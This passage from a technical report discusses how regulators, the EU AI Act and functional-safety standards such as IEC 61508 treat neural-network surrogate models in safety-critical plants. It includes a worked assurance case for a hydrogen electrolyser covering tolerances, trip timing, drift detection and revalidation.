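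An application can also affect safety indirectly. The regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown can also shut down the reactor, so the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than their designers intended.

CNSC, ONR and NRC write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance that an AI system is safe. They therefore suggest that confidence may have to come from the design of the whole system. For instance, conventional equipment can limit the AI's outputs to a range in which every value is safe. They also recommend the simplest technology that can do the job, which may mean not using AI.

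The paper is not binding, and its disclaimer states that it should not be read as requirements or guidance. If one of the three regulators accepts a use, the other two may still reject it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's report on deploying AI in nuclear power is also not binding, as it is a technical report, separate from the agency's safety standards. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the report as a broad introduction to current uses, data, explainability and the management of AI over its lifetime. In April 2026, the agency was still preparing a follow-up on safety and security.

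UK operators are legally required to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable. The law sets this goal without prescribing a method, so an operator may use a surrogate if the safety case justifies it. A supplier can build the network, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) stresses that the operator remains legally accountable.

### Limits on use and a way back

The RegLab project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) brought regulators, operators and developers together to examine an AI system that looks for anomalies in live reactor data at a hypothetical plant. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants suggested tight boundaries to keep such a system within the conditions it was trained on, and said that fixed rules or physics models could corroborate its output for high-stakes decisions.

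These suggestions match the input limits and fallbacks described in earlier sections. A surrogate repeats the errors of the physics model it learned from, so a measurement or a physics model with different assumptions would be a better check than that same model.

OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* states that participants also concluded that explainability alone is not enough where failure has serious consequences. The project, which has no power to set rules, recommended working groups on testing standards and on practical boundaries for AI applications. Sefta and Smeatham (2025), in *International Regulatory Sandbox*, give the project's end date as September 2027.

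Outside the nuclear industry, the most detailed advice concerns operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment. Nine cybersecurity and law-enforcement agencies from seven countries, with the US agency CISA as a co-lead, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It recommends that operators set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when an AI system's performance drops too low. It also recommends having a way to bypass or replace the AI system in an emergency, and staff who can run the equipment without it.

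The agencies encourage operators to follow these principles but do not require it, and they leave each operator to choose the thresholds. They advise limiting AI control of equipment without a person involved, which is hard to apply to a fast surrogate because nobody can review a new pump setting every second. But they also allow for safety thresholds and separate sensors that bring in a person when something looks wrong, which is more realistic for this kind of control.

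The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning similar advice as an addition to its voluntary AI risk framework. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines the addition, with examples that include plant monitoring for conditions outside "verified regions of validity" and physics-informed systems with verifiable performance guarantees. It is a two-page concept note from April 2026 that invites comments, so it contains no criteria that an operator could test a surrogate against.

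Searches for newer US nuclear documents may need a different term, because the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, following an executive order of 29 September 2026. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms cover the same technologies, so even a small neural-network surrogate may appear under the new name. The page mentions a September 2026 workshop on regulatory and technical questions about using these technologies in the nuclear sector, but no new rule.

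### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which is binding law, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or electricity, gas, heating and water supplies. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them and changed the definition of a safety component. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that it is in force.

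| System | Date from which the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Safety component in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under listed EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk AI intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

Machinery is now largely outside the second row, because the amendment leaves most of its AI requirements to machinery law.

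Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience or to optimise performance do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A developer therefore cannot avoid the rules just by calling a surrogate an optimiser.

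The European Commission has drafted guidelines on how to apply these terms. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, under the draft, a system counts as high-risk only if it also belongs to an operator that its government has designated as a critical entity. The same surrogate could therefore be high-risk at one plant but not at another.

Several examples in the European Commission's draft depend on whether separate protection exists. Under the draft, a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines is not a safety component, partly because existing safety systems keep working independently. A tool that forecasts electricity demand is also excluded, because other systems handle the core safety functions.

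Other examples are harder to tell apart. One system that McCann FitzGerald lists as high-risk detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. The Commission's examples also include a system that detects such anomalies for a human operator to check, which the Commission describes as having no direct safety function. The law firm Cuatrecasas points out that human involvement is not a reason to exclude a system under the draft, so human review cannot be what separates the two examples.

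For the electrolyser, the result probably depends on whether a separate gas detector and trip can stop the stack in time. If they can, a wrong prediction leads to lost production, but if the operator removes them and relies on the surrogate, it could cause an explosion. The detector affects the result only if the Act's list covers a hydrogen plant and the surrogate meets the definition of an AI system. Both are uncertain, because the list names gas but not hydrogen, and the Commission's earlier guidelines on that definition exclude some machine learning that only speeds up physics simulations.

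The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Functional safety standards

Engineers usually design automatic protection, such as the electrolyser's gas trip, to IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it. IEC 61508 is not law, but contracts and regulators often call for it. It defines four safety integrity levels. For protection that rarely has to act, each level limits the average probability that the protection fails when needed. The last column shows the result of applying the reasoning of the 59-run rule to these limits.

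| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Tests without a failure needed to show the upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 |

For conventional equipment, engineers rarely need that many tests, because they can calculate the probability from known failure rates. If a trip develops hidden faults at a rate λ, and technicians test it completely at intervals of T, then

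probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

A trip that develops one hidden fault per million hours and is tested yearly has a 0.0044 probability of failing on demand, which is within safety integrity level 2. The standard also requires measures against design mistakes, which this calculation does not cover.

A neural network has no comparable failure rate because it doesn't wear out, and it makes the same error every time it receives the same input. Its failure probability therefore depends on how often the plant produces inputs that the network gets wrong, which is hard to know in advance. Running 29,956 random cases through the physics model would be feasible for many surrogates, but it would measure agreement with that model on the cases chosen for the sample, not safety in the plant.

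IEC 61508 also limits the reliability that can be claimed for an ordinary control system. Under the 2010 edition, if the control system is not designed as a safety system, its operator cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. The control system must also be separate from the protection system. The edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4, but it predates most current uses of neural networks.

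Newer work deals with AI directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes three uses, each of which has an equivalent among surrogates:

- **AI inside a safety function:** a surrogate estimates the hydrogen content, and the trip acts on that estimate.
- **Conventional protection around AI:** a surrogate sets the load, and a gas detector can stop the stack.
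- **AI as a design tool:** a surrogate helps analysts choose the trip's settings.

This document is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. A more detailed specification, TS 22440, is in preparation. The proposal for its second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, again includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

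### How much confidence a model needs

DNV, a company that certifies ships and energy equipment, has a recommended practice for simulation models in general. It does not depend on whether a model is learned or physical. The slides DNV's *Accuracy and assurance in co-simulations* explain that the required confidence depends on the risk "that the model is fooling the user". An assessor finds the level from two ratings:

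| Uncertainty about whether the model represents reality | Minor consequence | Significant | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 3 | 4 | Not trusted |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The amount of checking depends on the level. The uncertainty rating takes account of the model's size and complexity, the accuracy of its inputs and numerical solution, and how new the design and application are.

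Suppose nobody has measured the electrolyser's membrane for years, so the uncertainty is high. If the surrogate is the only safeguard against an explosion, the consequence of a wrong prediction is catastrophic and the surrogate is "not trusted", however well it matches the physics model. Measuring the membrane might reduce the uncertainty to medium, which gives level 4. Adding an independent trip might reduce the consequence to a significant loss of production. The level is then 3, or 2 if the membrane measurement has also reduced the uncertainty to medium.

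DNV's method also includes a "design contract" between the people who build a model and those who use it. The contract records the model's purpose, required accuracy, maximum computing time, valid input ranges and assumptions, and how the model will signal that it is operating outside its valid range. For a surrogate, this would put the tolerance band, operating region and alarm in one document. DNV's method is a recommended practice, so it is binding only if a contract or regulator requires it.

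### Who sets the tolerance

None of the nuclear, cybersecurity or NIST documents described above sets a numerical tolerance for surrogates. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying a figure. DNV's matrix gives a level of confidence, while the accuracy requirement belongs in each model's design contract.

The closest numerical rules come from outside this work on AI. The grid operators AEMO and Energinet set tolerances for simulation models of power plants, and nuclear analysts use the 95/95 criterion. Both can apply to a learned model, but neither sets a general limit on how far a surrogate may differ from its physics model, so the operator has to derive that limit from the decision the surrogate supports and defend it.

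### An assurance case for the electrolyser surrogate

Suppose the illustrative electrolyser runs on wind power. Every second, a controller uses the surrogate to decide how far it can turn the stack down when the wind drops. The physics-model runs cover 0.5 to 2.0 A/cm² and 50 to 80 °C, including all four corners. The main claim is that the oxygen stream never reaches 4% hydrogen during operation.

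| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The surrogate only helps to set this stack's load | Tests show that it cannot change the trip's settings | Staff may start using its predictions for other decisions |
| Operating region | The controller uses it only from 0.63 to 2.0 A/cm² and 50 to 80 °C | Range limits, with physics runs at every corner | Membrane condition is not an input |
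| Surrogate tolerance | It underestimates the physics model by at most 0.3 points | Largest underestimate in 59 random cases was 0.28 points | The 95/95 claim allows larger errors in up to 5% of cases |
| Physics-model tolerance | It underestimates the plant by at most 0.6 points | Measurements on the new stack | Few measurements near minimum load, and the membrane ages |
| Alarm | It flags inputs unlike the training data | Tests on deliberately unfamiliar cases | It cannot detect a thinned membrane |
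| Fallback | A simple controller holds 1.0 A/cm² or stops the stack | Timed switching tests | Holding the load requires enough power |
| Gas detector | It reads within 0.2 points and responds within 30 seconds | Regular checks with test gas | Its reading can drift between checks |
| Trip | It stops the stack at a reading of 3.4%, or if current falls below 0.6 A/cm² | Complete shutdown tests | It may share a valve, power supply or computer with the controller |

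The two tolerances add up to the 0.9 percentage points used in the earlier margin calculation, which allows operation down to 0.63 A/cm², where the predicted hydrogen level is 3.1%. A proven bound could replace the 59 cases and remove the weakness in that row.

A reviewer who preferred the simplest technology would ask why the plant needs a surrogate. The illustrative formula does not include temperature, so a fixed minimum load of 0.63 A/cm² would do the same job. On a real stack, however, the safe minimum changes with temperature and pressure. The operator would need to show that adjusting the load with a surrogate adds enough flexibility to justify the extra complexity.

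#### Is the trip fast enough?

The gas detector also needs evidence, because a trip that acts too late offers little protection. Suppose the gas in the oxygen system mixes with a time constant of five minutes. After a change in load, the hydrogen content approaches its new value y_end as

y(t) = y_end − (y_end − y_start) · e^(−t/300)

where t is in seconds. The detector needs up to 30 seconds to respond. The plant needs another 10 to cut the current and start flushing the stack with nitrogen. Cutting the current alone would not be enough, because hydrogen would keep leaking while the stack made no fresh oxygen to dilute it.

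In a severe case, the membrane's leak has doubled to 0.02 A/cm² and the load drops to 0.6 A/cm². The hydrogen content then rises towards 0.04/0.64, or 6.25%. When the gas reaches the level at which the detector will read 3.4%, the true value may already be 3.6%. After 40 seconds it is

6.25 − (6.25 − 3.6) · e^(−40/300) = 3.93%

The trip therefore works, but by a small margin. Without the minimum-current limit, the load could fall to 0.1 A/cm², and even with a new membrane the hydrogen content would then reach 5.2% before the shutdown took effect. The current limit needs only a current sensor and a fixed threshold, so it can stop the stack before the hydrogen content rises. The result also depends on the size of the gas system. With a time constant of one minute instead of five, the severe case would end at 4.9%.

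The trip has to be independent of the surrogate in both its hardware and its settings. A detector on the same computer as the surrogate could fail with it. If engineers used the surrogate to choose the trip's settings, the surrogate's errors could affect both layers of protection.

### When to repeat the validation

An assurance case describes the plant and the surrogate as they were when its evidence was gathered. ONR says that planned changes and gradual shifts in data can invalidate earlier claims, but that not every change requires complete revalidation. The table applies that principle to the electrolyser.

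| Trigger | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the same physics runs | Physics model against plant, detector and trip tests | Surrogate errors, error bars, proved bounds and alarm threshold |
| New membrane | Surrogate against the existing physics model | Plant measurements, and new physics runs if the leak has changed |
| Revised physics model | Detector and trip tests | Reference data, surrogate, error tests, alarm and plant comparison |
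| Shift in operating conditions within the region | Proved bounds | Random error tests and error bars for the new conditions |
| Gradual change in the plant | Surrogate against physics model | Physics model against plant |
| Use on a different stack | General lessons about the method | The whole case |

Retraining a network is a real change even when the data are identical, as the accident networks with different random starting points showed. It may also have legal consequences, because a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 comes under the AI Act's requirements if its design changes significantly. An operator would have to judge whether retraining a network or giving it new inputs counts as such a change.

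#### Detecting drift in the membrane

CNSC, ONR and NRC distinguish data drift, in which operating data no longer resemble the original data, from model drift, in which the model no longer represents the underlying process. A thinning membrane in the electrolyser causes model drift. The operator can look for it by comparing the gas detector's readings with the surrogate's predictions.

Revalidating only when the difference reaches 0.6 points, the allowance for the physics model, can be too late because extra leakage has less effect at high load. The table shows the effect of a 20% increase in leakage, from 0.010 to 0.012 A/cm², which uses up almost the whole allowance at minimum load.

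| Current density (A/cm²) | Prediction (%) | True hydrogen content (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 3.08 | 3.67 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.34 | 0.38 |
| 2.0 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.20 |

If the plant always ran at 2.0 A/cm², the difference would reach 0.6 points only after the leak had grown by 62%. When the wind then dropped and the controller lowered the load to 0.63 A/cm², the hydrogen content would rise towards 4.9%, and only the trip would prevent an explosive mixture.

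It is better to calculate the leak L from each reading y, expressed as a fraction, and revalidate when it has grown by 20%:

L = y · i / (2 · (1 − y))

At 2.0 A/cm², however, the detector's error of 0.2 points is as large as the change it has to detect. The operator should therefore run the comparison at a lower load from time to time. A detector that reads too low would hide the drift and delay the trip, so its checks with test gas need to be independent of both.

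### Where the safety claim should rest

Many nuclear specialists would base the safety claim on independent conventional protection. According to ONR's summary of research it commissioned in 2026, there is no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure has significant consequences, but AI combined with other technologies could succeed in a wide range of nuclear applications.

A calculation for the electrolyser supports this view. Suppose the operator wants an explosive mixture less than once in 10,000 years. If the surrogate were the only safeguard, showing this from operating experience with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 plant-years without a failure. With an independent trip, the two rates multiply:

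dangerous events per year = demands on the trip per year × probability that the trip fails

IEC 61508 allows an ordinary control system to claim, at best, that it causes one demand every 11 years. At that rate, the trip may fail at most about once in 880 demands, which is within level 2. By the earlier formula, a trip with one hidden fault per million hours would need a complete test about every three months.

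The opposing view is that a learned model needs strong evidence of its own. ONR's project examined methods such as AMLAS, developed at the University of York, which builds an assurance case for a machine-learned component from its safety requirements, data, training and testing. ONR also notes that a network can be easier to validate if it performs one narrow task, and most surrogates fit that description. Because a surrogate can be compared with known equations, developers can sometimes prove a bound on its error, which is impossible for most other uses of AI.

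Even with independent protection, safety depends on the surrogate's quality. The calculation assumes one demand every 11 years, and it would take about 34 plant-years without a demand to support that figure from operation alone. If a poor surrogate triggered the trip every month, the expected rate of dangerous events would be more than 100 times as high, and IEC 61508 would no longer class the trip as protection that rarely has to act. The reactor that shuts down too often because of poor turbine maintenance has the same problem.

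For the electrolyser, the claim that the plant will not explode should therefore rest on the detector, current limit and trip. Evidence about the surrogate should support a weaker claim about how often these protections have to act. The operator can check that claim by counting trips, and more trips than expected is itself a reason to revalidate the surrogate.

This division is not possible everywhere. CNSC, ONR and NRC acknowledge that conventional technology cannot always prevent the consequences of an AI failure. A power grid, for example, cannot be shut down harmlessly. In safety analysis, no sensor can detect that a forecast of a hypothetical accident is wrong. The independent check is another calculation, such as a new run of the accident code, and the claim depends on how well experiments support that code.
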